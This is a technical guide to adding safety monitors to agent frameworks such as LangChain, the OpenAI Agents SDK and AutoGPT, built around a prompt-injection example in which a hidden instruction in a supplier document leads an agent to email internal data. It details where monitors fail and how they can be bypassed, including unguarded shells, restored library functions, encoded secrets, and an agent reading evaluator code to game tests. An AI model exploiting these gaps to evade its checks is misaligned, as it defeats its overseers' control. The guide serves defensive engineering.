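# Adding safety monitors to existing agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGPT

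## How an agent framework runs a tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The function might query a database or send an email. Many developers use an agent framework instead of writing the surrounding program themselves. The framework is a library or runtime that supplies the loop, the interface to the tools and the stored state. LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGPT are among the best known.

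A safety monitor inspects an agent's proposed or completed actions and may block, change, pause or record them. Most frameworks came into use without a monitor that checks each tool call, so a developer who wants one usually has to add it to an agent that already runs. What the monitor can do depends on where it sits on the path from the user's request to the tool's result.

### From request to result

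A finance assistant might have three tools: `read_file` (which returns a document's contents), `send_email`, and `pay_invoice` (which transfers money). An employee asks it to summarise a document from a supplier. Someone has placed an instruction in the document, perhaps in white type on a white page, to email internal data to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction.

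The application first sends the model the employee's message, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a definition of each tool. Each definition contains the tool's name, a description of when to use it, and a schema for its arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The model has no other connection to the tools. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a request, and ordinary code determines what happens to it.

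For the summary, the model replies with a call to `read_file` and the path of the document. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a format in which each call includes the function's name, the arguments as JSON text, and an identifier that links the result to the call. A reply can contain zero, one or several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume several. A monitor that inspects only the first call would let the others through.

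The framework next parses the JSON arguments into values and dispatches the call by looking up the requested function and passing it those values. OpenAI's sample code does this with a switch over function names, including `send_email`, and raises an error for any name not on the list. It doesn't check whether a particular email should be sent. The sample is meant to teach dispatch, but a working agent can run on little more code than this.

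Then the function runs. `read_file` changes nothing outside the agent, but `send_email` and `pay_invoice` have side effects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in six agent frameworks, places the side effect at the commit point, after which the tool cannot reverse the action by itself. For `send_email`, this is when the mail system has accepted the message, and for `pay_invoice`, it is when the request that captures the payment has gone out. A monitor can prevent the effect until then.

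Finally, the framework appends the function's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The reference page for *create_agent*, the LangChain function that builds an agent, describes this loop as two alternating nodes. The tools node runs the requested calls and adds each result as a message, and then the model node calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without any tool calls. An agent that keeps calling tools stops only at a step limit, which LangChain sets at 9,999 unless the developer lowers it.

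In the finance example, when the framework calls the model again, the conversation contains the supplier's document, including the hidden instruction. If the model follows that instruction, it calls `send_email` with an outside recipient and internal data in the body, possibly after another `read_file` call to fetch the data. The `send_email` call names an existing tool and its arguments fit the schema, so the framework parses, dispatches and executes it exactly as it did the harmless call.

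*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing rules that constrain agents, describes the agent's choice as aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ), where the action at step i depends on the user's instruction u and the current state sᵢ. The action produces an observation ωᵢ, from which the agent derives its next state, sᵢ₊₁ = Π(ωᵢ). The weakness is that the supplier's text, though never part of u, enters as ωᵢ, becomes part of the state, and influences the next action with nothing to mark it as coming from an outside source.

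### Where a monitor can attach

A monitor can attach at several places on this path, and each gives access to different information.

| Place | What is visible there | In the finance example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The conversation so far and the tools on offer | A request for a summary, which needs neither `send_email` nor `pay_invoice` |
| After the model's reply | The name and arguments of every proposed call, before any of them runs | An email to an outside address |
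| Around the tool's function | The parsed values on their way into one particular function | The exact recipient and body |
| Inside the tool | What the function makes of those values, such as the real file behind a path | A path that leads to a payroll folder |
| On the result, before the model receives it | The data that the tool has produced | The hidden instruction itself |
| Outside the agent's process, at a gateway or on the network | Requests leaving the program, often without the conversation that led to them | A connection to a mail server |
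| In the trace, after the run | The ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results | The whole sequence, once the email has gone |

Frameworks differ in how many of these places they open to outside code. Strands Agents, for example, emits events before and after each agent invocation, model call and tool execution.

To enforce a decision, a monitor has to run between the proposal and the commit point, and the framework has to wait for its result and act on it. A component that only logs each call can't stop it, even if it is notified before the tool runs, because the call goes ahead regardless. Wang and colleagues express enforcement as a function E(τᵢ, aᵢ), which evaluates the planned action aᵢ together with the trajectory τᵢ, the sequence of states and actions so far. If the evaluation result is unsafe, the system replaces aᵢ with a different action. The trajectory matters because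 an email to an outside address may be routine for a finance assistant but suspicious after the assistant has read a stranger's document.

A monitor inside the loop cannot block every tool call. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and the application usually receives the reply only after these operations have finished, so a monitor in the developer's code can record what happened but not prevent it. One exception is when the model requests one of these tools in the same group of calls as a tool that the application runs. Control then returns to the application before the server tool starts. The dependable but cruder control is to leave the server tool out of the request, since the model can use it only if the developer enables it there.

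The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, also moves execution out of the agent's program. It lets agents discover and call external tools on servers that follow the protocol (Microsoft, 2026). The finance assistant's `pay_invoice` might sit on such a server, run by the accounting department or an outside vendor. A monitor in the assistant's process could still check the name and arguments of each call, but not what the server does with them. Discovery also means that a tool can become available after the developer has written the monitor's rules. Steinder and Franke (2026) observe in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that MCP defines how agents communicate but not how to guarantee safe or observable execution.

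### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a yardstick for enforcing components since 1972. A panel advising the US Air Force was looking for a way to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and its main worry was the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes a program to get round the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor: every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device has to pass a check against a list of what is authorised. The mechanism that carries out the check must meet three requirements:

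- It is always invoked.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests that are demonstrably complete.

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a monitor always be invoked. For an agent, this means every relevant action must pass through the monitor. Anderson concluded that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and testable. By that standard, a tool that can reach the mail server without passing through the monitor is part of the monitor, whether or not anyone designed it to be.

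Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not cover everything. Treating the supervisor as the monitor did not work either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Penetration exercises had also broken its defences several times.

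An agent that can write and run Python can bypass a check on `send_email` by contacting a mail server directly. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) lists `execute_python_code` among the web and file commands that AutoGPT offered at the time. Judging by common practice, Naihin and colleagues assumed that such an agent might run directly on the user's operating system, with full administrative rights and no container or virtual machine. They placed their monitor immediately before any web or file action, which covers far more than a check on one named tool. But an agent with those rights could in principle rewrite the monitor's files, so the monitor would not be tamper-proof. Khan, who built an external gate for side effects, states that its guarantees hold only if every path to a side effect goes through the gate.

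The size requirement also rules out some monitors. A short rule that compares an email's recipient with a list of approved addresses can meet it, but a language model that judges whether an email looks suspicious is too large, though its judgement may be useful in practice.

Anderson was pessimistic about adding any of this late. If a system's designers had not built security in from the start, he saw "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit." He allowed one restricted case, in which a secure query system could run on an existing commercial machine if its monitor checked every reference to the database and users had only the query functions, with no way to write their own programs. Even then, the operators had to trust whoever had built and maintained the underlying software. The finance assistant, with its three fixed tools, resembles that query system, while an agent that can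 execute arbitrary Python resembles the general-purpose machine that worried the panel. A retrofit is therefore much more likely to work for the finance assistant, but becomes less likely to work with each general-purpose tool added.

### The frameworks and their origins

LangChain appeared in October 2022 as a Python package of model interfaces and "chains", which are predetermined sequences of steps. LangChain's *Philosophy* dates the library's first general-purpose agents to December of that year. They followed the ReAct ("reasoning and acting") method. The model wrote its tool call as JSON text, and the library parsed the text to determine which tool to run. LangChain switched to structured data when model providers began returning tool calls in that form.

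LangChain later recalled getting a lot of negative feedback from users around the summer of 2023. Its high-level interfaces were quick to start with but gave developers too little control over the exact flow of an agent. In February 2024, the company released LangGraph, a lower-level library meant to provide that control. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, replaced all the earlier chains and agents with a single agent that runs on LangGraph. It also introduced middleware, which is code that wraps a model call or tool call. LangChain is now the configurable upper layer, and LangGraph is the runtime beneath it. Developers who do not want to upgrade can keep running their old agents with a separate package, `langchain-classic`.

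AutoGPT, an open-source project that Toran Bruce Richards started in 2023, became known for pursuing a user's goal through a loop of web, file and code commands. It is now a platform where users build agents from ready-made blocks, so a monitor written for the 2023 command loop would have to attach at a different point.

Microsoft had two frameworks, Semantic Kernel for enterprise systems and AutoGen, a Microsoft Research project that explored how several agents could work together. In October 2025 it introduced Microsoft Agent Framework to succeed both, and version 1.0 followed on 3 April 2026 with middleware and migration assistants for existing code. AutoGen is now in maintenance, according to Khan. When Microsoft (2025) explained the merger, it listed observability, compliance hooks and security among the things that open-source frameworks lacked. Microsoft was promoting a replacement,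 but it was also acknowledging gaps in both of its own products.

### Why developers retrofit

This history explains part of the demand for adding monitors to existing agents. An agent written for LangChain in 2024, or for AutoGen, may still be doing useful work on a version the framework's developers have moved on from. Switching to a newer framework means rewriting parts of the agent and testing it again, so adding a monitor to the existing agent can look like less work.

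Larger companies also tend to have more than one framework. Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, count dozens of frameworks and protocols, with no agreement on what any of them must guarantee. An agent written for LangGraph does not run on CrewAI, another framework, and one framework's tools cannot audit an authorisation policy written for another. If the finance assistant runs on LangGraph and a colleague's procurement assistant runs on CrewAI, the same ban on mailing out internal data has to be coded twice, and the two versions can become inconsistent. Regulators, meanwhile, may expect one company-wide record of who did what. Steinder and Franke also cite a UC Berkeley study reporting that teams often discard their framework between prototype and production. A monitor that depends on that framework's hooks would then stop working. They propose a common platform layer beneath all agents,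 comparable to an operating system, but they say the field is still experimenting and has no such layer.

Even if a framework had a good built-in monitor, someone would still have to write the rules, because organisations differ in what they allow. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adjusts medication doses automatically, which a research laboratory might permit but a hospital would not. They also describe a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The payment is routine until a new employee called Bob is added to the user's contacts, when the same request can send the money to the wrong person. Their rule has the agent ask for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. For `pay_invoice`, one firm might accept any bill from a known supplier, while another might want a person to approve every payment above a fixed sum. A framework's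 developers cannot know which suppliers a firm recognises or what the sum should be.

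## Hooks and middleware that frameworks provide

The least disruptive place to run such rules is a hook, a point where the framework runs code supplied by the developer. The developer registers a function when building the agent, without having to change the loop, tools or prompts. A hook can enforce rules only if the framework acts on the function's result. LangChain has one mechanism that ignores the result and another that acts on it.

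### LangChain callbacks

Callbacks are the older mechanism. A callback handler is an object whose methods are named after events. The framework calls `on_tool_start` just before a tool's function runs and `on_llm_end` when a model has replied. Developers mostly use handlers for tracing, but they may be tempted to use them for enforcement too, because agents that still run on `langchain-classic` have no middleware. A monitor could read an email's recipient in `on_tool_start` and raise an exception if the address is outside the company.

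By default, the exception does not stop the action. In LangChain 0.3's source code, the `handle_event` function catches the exception, logs a warning and moves on to the next handler. It raises the exception again only if the handler's `raise_error` attribute is true, and LangChain's current reference page, *raise_error*, lists the default as false. Supermodel Tools' *handle_event()* reproduces newer code with the same logic. The finance assistant would therefore still send the email, and LangChain would log the monitor's exception as a warning.

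Setting `raise_error = True` on the handler closes the main gap but leaves three smaller ones. LangChain logs `NotImplementedError` and never re-raises it, whatever the setting. Python programmers use that exception to mark unfinished code, so a policy with an unwritten branch would let through any calls that reach it. An asynchronous handler also can't stop a call by raising an exception when the agent runs synchronously, because LangChain passes the handler to a helper that logs every exception without checking `raise_error`. When a synchronous handler does stop a call, the handlers after it in the list never receive the event, so a logger placed after the monitor would have no record of the refused call.

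`handle_event` also discards whatever a handler returns, which matters for monitors that return a verdict. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor that returns ALLOW, WARN, BLOCK or REVIEW before each action. If the monitor fails, the verdict is REVIEW, which holds the action for a person or a second policy, and 13 regression tests check that behaviour. In a LangChain callback, the verdict would have no effect without extra code to turn BLOCK and REVIEW into exceptions. Yang accurately describes LangChain's callbacks as hook points without built-in safety semantics.

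LangChain passes inheritable callback handlers down to child runs, so a single handler can receive events from a sub-agent that the main agent starts. This makes callbacks good for observing agents, even where they are a poor way to control them.

### LangChain middleware

Middleware suits enforcement much better. The developer passes a list of middleware to `create_agent`, and each item can define one or more hooks. LangChain's *Custom middleware* distinguishes node-style hooks, which run at a fixed point in the loop, from wrap-style hooks, which enclose a call.

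`before_model` is a node-style hook that receives the agent's state, including the messages so far, and a runtime object. It returns nothing or a dictionary of changes to the state. The dictionary can include `jump_to`, which sends the run to the model, the tools or the end, if the developer has declared that destination in advance. One of LangChain's samples uses `jump_to` to end a run when the conversation reaches 50 messages.

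`after_model` receives and returns the same things, but it runs after the model replies and before any of the proposed tool calls start. A monitor can therefore check the calls together and detect, for example, that one reply contains five payments. LangChain's sample for this hook searches the reply's text for the word "BLOCKED" and ends the run if it finds it. A monitor that checks actions has to read the message's list of tool calls instead, because a reply can contain a payment call without any text.

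`wrap_model_call` receives a handler function and a request containing the messages, system prompt, model and available tools. The wrapper calls `handler(request)` to run the model, then returns the response. It can also change the request first, for instance by removing `send_email` and `pay_invoice` while the assistant is summarising a document. Removing a tool from the request may not be enough. LangChain's filtering method requires the developer to register every tool when creating the agent, so the tools node still has `send_email`. If the model called it anyway, perhaps because the supplier's document mentioned the function, the node might run it.

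The most useful hook for stopping side effects is `wrap_tool_call`. According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* reference page, its request contains the tool call, the tool object, the agent's state and the runtime. The handler executes the tool, so if the wrapper returns without calling the handler, the tool never runs. The wrapper returns either a `ToolMessage`, which the model receives as the tool's result, or a `Command`, which can also update the agent's state.

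The following middleware refuses emails to addresses outside the company `example.com`:

```python
import re
from langchain.agents import create_agent
from langchain.agents.middleware import wrap_tool_call
from langchain.messages import ToolMessage

INTERNAL = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9._+-]+@example\.com", re.IGNORECASE)

@wrap_tool_call
def refuse_outside_email(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
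    if call["name"] != "send_email":
        return handler(request)          # another tool: proceed

    recipient = str(call["args"].get("to", ""))
    if INTERNAL.fullmatch(recipient):
        return handler(request)          # internal address: proceed

    return ToolMessage(                  # refuse: handler never called
        content="send_email did not run. Company policy forbids email "
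                "to this recipient. Do not retry. Tell the user.",
        tool_call_id=call["id"],
        status="error",
    )

agent = create_agent(
    model="gpt-5.4",
    tools=[read_file, send_email, pay_invoice],
    middleware=[refuse_outside_email],
)
```

`fullmatch` requires the whole recipient field to be one internal address. A check on the ending alone would accept "thief@elsewhere.net, boss@example.com". The example blocks the call if the address is missing or in an unexpected form. A real `send_email` may also have CC and BCC fields, which the rule would have to cover. An agent that runs asynchronously needs the same check in `awrap_tool_call`.

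A wrapper can also keep a record of earlier steps. For example, it could return a `Command` after `read_file` to record in the agent's state that the assistant has read a supplier's document. The check on `send_email` could then apply a stricter rule for the rest of the run. This is a simple way to use the trajectory, which Wang and colleagues include in their definition of enforcement.

### What the model receives after a refusal

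The refusal enters the conversation as the tool's result, and the model reads it on the next turn, so it has to make clear that the action did not happen. LangChain's guide to its approval middleware, *Human-in-the-loop*, shows a rejected call reaching the model with an error status and the reviewer's reason. The middleware also has a `respond` option, which lets a person answer in place of a tool. LangChain warns against using it to reject a tool call that has side effects, because the model receives the answer as a successful result. If a reviewer used it to answer "not this one" to a `send_email` call, the assistant might tell the employee that the email had been sent.

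Changing a call creates a different problem because the conversation still contains the model's original arguments. LangChain's approval middleware adds a notice to the result of an edited call, with the arguments actually used, a statement that the change was deliberate, and an instruction not to repeat the original call. LangChain warns that large changes can lead the model to run the tool several times. Refusing to send an email to a forbidden address is usually simpler than substituting another recipient.

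How much the message should explain depends on why the model made the call. OpenAI's sample code for a tool check looks for text beginning with `sk-`, a common prefix for secret keys, and returns "Remove secrets before calling this tool." That helps a model that included a key by accident, but a model following an attacker's instruction could encode the key to hide the prefix and try again. Where prompt injection is a concern, the message should state the policy but not how the check works. The middleware can also count refusals in the agent's state and end the run after a few.

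### Order and errors

Several middlewares on one agent can interfere with each other. In LangChain, the `before_` hooks run in list order, and the `after_` hooks run in reverse. The wrappers nest, with the first in the list outermost, so a tool call passes through them from first to last and the result passes back from last to first.

LangChain advises developers to place critical middleware first, but this can be the wrong position for a monitor that checks arguments. If `refuse_outside_email` comes first and a later wrapper replaces the recipient with an address from the customer database, the monitor will have approved an address that the tool does not use. The check belongs in the last wrapper, which receives the final arguments. A monitor that searches results for hidden instructions belongs first, where it receives the result after every other wrapper has changed it. A developer who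 wants both checks can put a separate middleware at each end.

The order of middleware also matters when a tool call is retried. LangChain's built-in `ToolRetryMiddleware` runs a failed tool again after a delay. A monitor outside it checks the call once, while a monitor inside it checks every attempt, which is better for a rule that limits the number of payments. But neither position makes it safe to retry a payment. If `pay_invoice` sends the money and then loses its connection, a retry may pay the supplier again.

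Monitor errors are less dangerous in a tool wrapper than in a callback. LangChain lets an exception from the wrapper propagate unless the developer has configured `handle_tool_errors` on the tools node. Either way, the email is not sent if the error occurs before the wrapper calls the handler. If the monitor crashes afterwards, while inspecting the result, the email has already been sent, and a model that receives only an error may send it again.

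LangChain's guide also recommends that middleware errors not crash the agent. For a safety monitor, this is good advice only if the wrapper catches the error and returns a refusal. A wrapper that catches the error and then calls the handler fails open, meaning it lets actions through when the monitor isn't working.

### Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents in Python or TypeScript, provides checks called guardrails. They attach to the user's input, the agent's final output or an individual tool, and only some run before side effects occur.

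Input guardrails check the user's initial message, and only for the first agent in a workflow. By default, the SDK runs them in parallel with the agent to save time. OpenAI's TypeScript guide, *Guardrails*, warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check to finish. Neither setting would help the finance assistant, because the employee's request is harmless and the hidden instruction arrives later, in the result of `read_file`.

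Output guardrails check the last agent's final answer. They can stop a bad summary from reaching the employee, but they run too late to stop an email that the agent sent while preparing the summary.

Tool guardrails are the SDK's closest equivalent to `wrap_tool_call`. The developer attaches them to a tool, and they run each time an agent calls it. A guardrail that runs before the tool can allow the call, skip it and return a message to the model, or halt the run with an error. A guardrail that runs after the tool can allow the result, replace it with a message, or halt the run with an error. The check on outside addresses belongs before `send_email`, and a search for hidden instructions could run after `read_file`. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

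Attaching the check to the tool helps when several agents share the tool. In LangChain, middleware belongs to an agent, so a sub-agent with its own copy of `send_email` needs its own middleware. The main agent's wrapper intercepts the call that starts the sub-agent but not the calls that the sub-agent makes. In OpenAI's SDK, a tool's guardrail applies whichever agent calls the tool. But the developer must remember to add a guardrail to every tool, and a new payment tool is unprotected until they do.

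Tool guardrails also miss several kinds of action. According to the Python edition of *Guardrails*, they apply only to function tools that the developer has defined. They do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools for web search, file search, code interpretation, image generation and MCP, or the SDK's built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. These built-in tools can do far more damage than most custom functions, and an agent with a guarded `send_email` could bypass the check by sending the email from an unguarded shell.

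Delegation between agents is another gap in tool guardrails. OpenAI explains that the model receives a handoff, which passes the conversation to another agent, as something like a function tool, but the SDK runs it separately. Tool guardrails therefore do not check the handoff itself. `Agent.as_tool()`, which turns an agent into a tool for another agent, has no direct option for them either. Developers can still check side effects by putting guardrails on function tools inside the second agent.

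The SDK emits events when a tool starts and ends. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* describes these events as observe-only, meaning a monitor attached to them could record a tool call but not block it. Arcjet sells a product that guards tools in the same SDK, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the claim is easy to test by raising an error in the event handler and checking whether the tool still runs.

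Even a check copied from official documentation is worth testing. One TypeScript sample in OpenAI's guide is meant to stop users from asking a support agent to do their maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so the guardrail triggers only when the request is not homework. Testing it with one permitted and one forbidden request would reveal the mistake.

### Hooks in coding agents and other frameworks

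Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode are finished programs, so their users attach checks through configuration or plugins instead of editing the loop. A hook often runs as a separate, short-lived process. The agent starts the process, passes it a JSON description of the event and reads a JSON response. The hook can be written in any programming language, but it keeps no memory between calls, so any fact needed later, such as whether the agent has read an untrusted file, has to be stored outside the process. The developer also needs to find out whether the agent proceeds when a hook crashes or takes too long. The safest way to test this is to break the hook deliberately and try a harmless call.

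*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) gives a detailed example of adding hooks to an existing agent. Its system, EvoTrias, turns a coding agent into one that repeatedly writes and improves programs, while a separate evaluator scores them. An agent that could read the evaluator's source code might write programs that fit its test cases without solving the problem. EvoTrias therefore runs permission hooks before every tool call. The hooks block attempts to read the evaluator's files or another task's results, and they limit the shell to the evaluator command. Allowing only one command is much easier than recognising every command that could reveal a file.

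EvoTrias also uses hooks to record when a sub-agent starts or stops. The hooks rely on events that only the runtime can emit, so the schedule does not depend on what an agent reports about its own progress. A thin adapter translates each coding agent's native events into a common form without changing the agent. Besides using hooks, Ai and colleagues tell the agent not to read the evaluator and, where the benchmark allows it, run the evaluator as an isolated service. They aimed to keep benchmark scores valid, a narrower task than preventing every harmful action on a developer's computer.

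Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a plugin system, and Microsoft Agent Framework has a middleware pipeline. Developers can't tell from a name such as "plugin" or "middleware" whether a monitor's refusal will block a tool call, as LangChain's callbacks show. They can test this by registering a monitor that refuses everything, then calling a harmless tool from both the main agent and a sub-agent.

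The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Observe | Block | Edit | Sub-agents | Tools run by the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain callbacks | Yes | Only by exception, with `raise_error` set | No | Yes, if the handler is inheritable | Only afterwards, in the model's reply |
| LangChain middleware | Yes | Yes | Arguments and results | Only if the sub-agent has the middleware too | Can withhold the tool from the model, but not wrap its execution |
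| OpenAI input guardrails | The user's first message | The run, but by default perhaps after tools have run | No | First agent only | Only by stopping the run before it starts |
| OpenAI output guardrails | The final answer | The answer, after any side effects | No | Last agent only | No |
| OpenAI tool guardrails | Arguments and results | Yes | Can replace the result | Yes, on each guarded function tool | No |
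| Coding-agent hooks, as in EvoTrias | Yes | Yes | Depends on the agent | Yes | Depends on the agent |

The last column is weak throughout because those tools run outside the developer's program.

### One policy engine behind several hooks

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project released in April 2026, is meant to let a company write a rule once and apply it across several frameworks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes seven packages, available in Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET. Agent OS, the policy engine, checks actions against rules written in YAML, a configuration format, or in Rego or Cedar, two policy languages.

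The engine connects to each framework through an adapter, which uses the framework's own hook to intercept an action, requests a decision from the engine and must then enforce that decision. The toolkit uses callback handlers in LangChain, task decorators in CrewAI, plugins in Google ADK and middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework. At release, Microsoft had also published adapters for LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK as Python packages. Haystack's own code included an integration, and an adapter for PydanticAI was working. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, offered the governance plugin in its marketplace. The agents do not need rewriting, and the company can change a rule in one place.

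An OpenAI tutorial on governing agents uses a similar arrangement, keeping the policy in a separate code repository and installing it as a package. Sharing the policy this way prevents inconsistent copies, but the frameworks' hooks still differ in strength.

If a LangChain adapter signals a refusal by raising an exception in a callback handler, the handler must have `raise_error` set. Otherwise, LangChain will log the refusal and still run the tool. Anyone who installs the toolkit on a LangChain agent should test this before letting the agent make payments. The engine is also stateless, meaning it keeps no record between decisions. To apply a stricter rule after the assistant has read a supplier's document, the adapter would have to include that history in each request.

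Microsoft reports that the engine makes 99% of its decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds, but Help Net Security doesn't specify the hardware or rule set behind this figure. The figure is plausible for a small set of rules held in memory, and even a delay ten times longer would hardly be noticeable beside a model call that takes a second or more. It would not cover a policy that has to wait for a language model or a person.

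Microsoft said it intended to move the toolkit to a foundation so that a wider community could govern it. The project came with more than 9,500 tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to find crashes. The tests suggest careful engineering, but a company still has to check its own installation. Help Net Security describes the engine as intercepting every agent action, but it can only intercept actions that reach it. If an adapter for the OpenAI SDK relied on tool guardrails, the built-in shell tool would run without the engine receiving a request.

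## Patching the agent loop where no hook fits

Some agents run on code with no hook that can reliably refuse a tool call. LangChain's older `AgentExecutor` class has callbacks but no middleware, and a hand-written loop may have neither. Developers can still change the program itself to add a check around each tool, in the function that dispatches tool calls, or in the libraries that the tools use to reach the outside world.

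### Wrapping the tools

The simplest change is to give the agent a substitute for each dangerous tool. For `send_email`, for example, the developer writes a function that takes the same arguments, checks them, and calls the original only if they pass. The developer then replaces the original with this function in the agent's tool list. The substitute must keep the same name, description and argument schema, because the model uses them to choose tools. LangChain expects any plain function supplied as a tool to have type hints and a docstring, and Python's `functools.wraps` copies both to the substitute.

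Wrapping tools works in almost any framework, since the developer usually supplies them. It also relies on very little of the framework's internal code, so an update is unlikely to break it.

The weakness of wrapping tools is that it can miss some calls. If `pay_invoice` emails a receipt by calling the original `send_email` function, that email skips the check. A LangChain tool can have separate synchronous and asynchronous functions, and both need wrapping. The program can wrap tools from an MCP server only after it connects and discovers them. Tools that the model provider runs can't be wrapped at all, because they appear in LangChain's tool list as dictionaries with no local function.

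A wrapper receives the tool's arguments but usually not the conversation. To apply a stricter rule to emails after the assistant has read a supplier's document, the wrappers around `read_file` and `send_email` need a shared record. Each run needs its own record, or one employee's document could block another employee's email.

### Replacing the dispatch function

A developer can put one check in the function that runs all the tools instead of wrapping each tool. To do this, the developer patches the framework, replacing that function at run time with a version that adds the check. Python allows this because the interpreter looks up a method each time the program calls it.

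In LangChain 0.3, `AgentExecutor` takes each step through a function called `_iter_next_step`, which asks the model what to do next. If the model gives a final answer, the function returns it and the loop ends. If the model proposes actions, the function first passes all of them to its caller, then runs them one by one through `_perform_agent_action`, which finds each tool by name and calls it. A patch on `_perform_agent_action` can refuse one call and let the others in the same reply go ahead:

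```python
from langchain.agents import AgentExecutor      # LangChain 0.3
from langchain_core.agents import AgentStep

original = AgentExecutor._perform_agent_action

def checked(self, tools, colors, action, run_manager=None):
    if is_allowed(action.tool, action.tool_input):
        return original(self, tools, colors, action, run_manager)
    return AgentStep(
        action=action,
        observation=f"{action.tool} did not run. "
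                    "Company policy forbids this call.",
    )

AgentExecutor._perform_agent_action = checked
```

`is_allowed` stands for the company's own rules. `AgentStep` pairs an action with the result text that the model receives, so the refusal reaches the model like any other tool output. If `is_allowed` crashes, the exception ends the run before the tool starts, so the monitor fails closed. Some LangChain tools have a `return_direct` setting, which sends the result straight to the user as the final answer. If the model calls only such a tool, the employee will receive the refusal, so its wording should make sense to a person too.

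A check on the return value of `_take_next_step`, which `AgentExecutor`'s main loop calls, would run too late to block a tool call. That function collects everything `_iter_next_step` produces, including the tools' results, before it returns, so the check would find the forbidden email only after the agent had sent it.

The patch above also misses every asynchronous run. LangChain handles those with a second set of functions, `_aiter_next_step` and `_aperform_agent_action`, which need their own patch. The asynchronous version runs all the calls from one reply at the same time, so two payments might each pass the check before the monitor has recorded either, and together exceed the spending limit. The monitor therefore has to reserve the amount as part of the check instead of recording it after the payment succeeds.

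Agents built on LangGraph don't use `AgentExecutor`, so the patch has no effect on them. A developer who assembled a LangGraph agent by hand can instead replace its tools node with one that checks calls. The `agentspec-langgraph` package supplies such a node and can connect it to OPA, a policy engine. The package comes from a project called AgentSpec, which is separate from Wang and colleagues' research system of the same name.

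### Instrumenting the libraries

A check on dispatch doesn't cover what happens inside a tool. If the finance assistant had a tool for running Python, the monitor would receive a whole program as the call's argument. It would have to work out from the text whether the program sends email, and the code could obscure this, for example by assembling the server's address from fragments.

A check in the mail library avoids this problem. The developer replaces the function in Python's `smtplib` that passes a message to the mail server, so the check receives the actual recipients just before the commit point. The same method works for functions that make web requests, open files or start other programs. Python also offers audit hooks, which the interpreter calls on events such as opening a file or connecting to a network address. Raising an exception in the hook stops the operation.

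A library check covers emails from unwrapped tools, sub-agents, and model-written code, as long as they run in the same process and use that library. The check receives a web address and some data, but not the tool's name or the employee's request, so a payment and a balance enquiry to the same bank may look similar. The application's own traffic, including its requests to the model provider, uses the same libraries, so a rule that blocks every unfamiliar address could stop the agent from working at all.

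Library checks miss anything that happens outside the Python process. For example, a shell command that starts `curl`, a common program for web requests, makes its connection outside Python. The check on starting programs could block `curl` by name, but it would also have to recognise every other program that can make web requests. If code written by the model runs in the same process as the patch, it can also restore the original library function. According to Python's documentation, malicious code can easily bypass audit hooks too. Library checks are useful against mistakes and careless code, but an agent that runs arbitrary programs needs a barrier outside its own process.

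### Where a check goes in AutoGPT

The 2023 version of AutoGPT asked the model for a named command with arguments, then ran the matching function, by default only after the user authorised it. The `--continuous` option removed that authorisation step. AutoGPT's guide to what is now the "classic" agent warns that this mode is potentially dangerous and that the program may run forever. A separate option limits the number of continuous steps, but not what the agent does in them.

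The best place for a patch is just before the program runs the function, after it has read the command and obtained any authorisation. One check there covers all commands. Naihin and colleagues put their language-model-based monitor in nearly the same place. In continuous mode, this may be the only check before the model's command runs on the user's computer.

Developers can remove commands from AutoGPT by listing them under `DISABLED_COMMANDS`, although AutoGPT recommends removing the component that provides them. Its example disables `execute_python_code` and `execute_python_file`, but an agent that still has a shell command may be able to start Python from the shell. The `RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE` setting limits the agent's file access to one folder. Developers should test whether it also restricts programs that the agent runs.

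Early AutoGPT documentation describes a self-feedback mode, in which the agent checks whether its actions fit its current goals. This is a weak defence against prompt injection, because an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction is then checking its own actions.

Some programs called AutoGPT don't contain the original project's code. LangChain, for example, published its own version of the AutoGPT loop, which takes a list of LangChain tools and asks for human input only if the developer turns that on. A patch for the original agent won't work on this version, but wrapped tools will.

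On the current AutoGPT platform, users instead build an agent by connecting blocks on a canvas. AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* describes each block as a single action, such as generating text or calling an outside service. The finance assistant might have one block that reads a document, one that summarises it and one that sends an email. A user can put a checking block before the email block without writing a patch. But this protects only that connection, so anyone who later connects another block directly to the email block bypasses the check.

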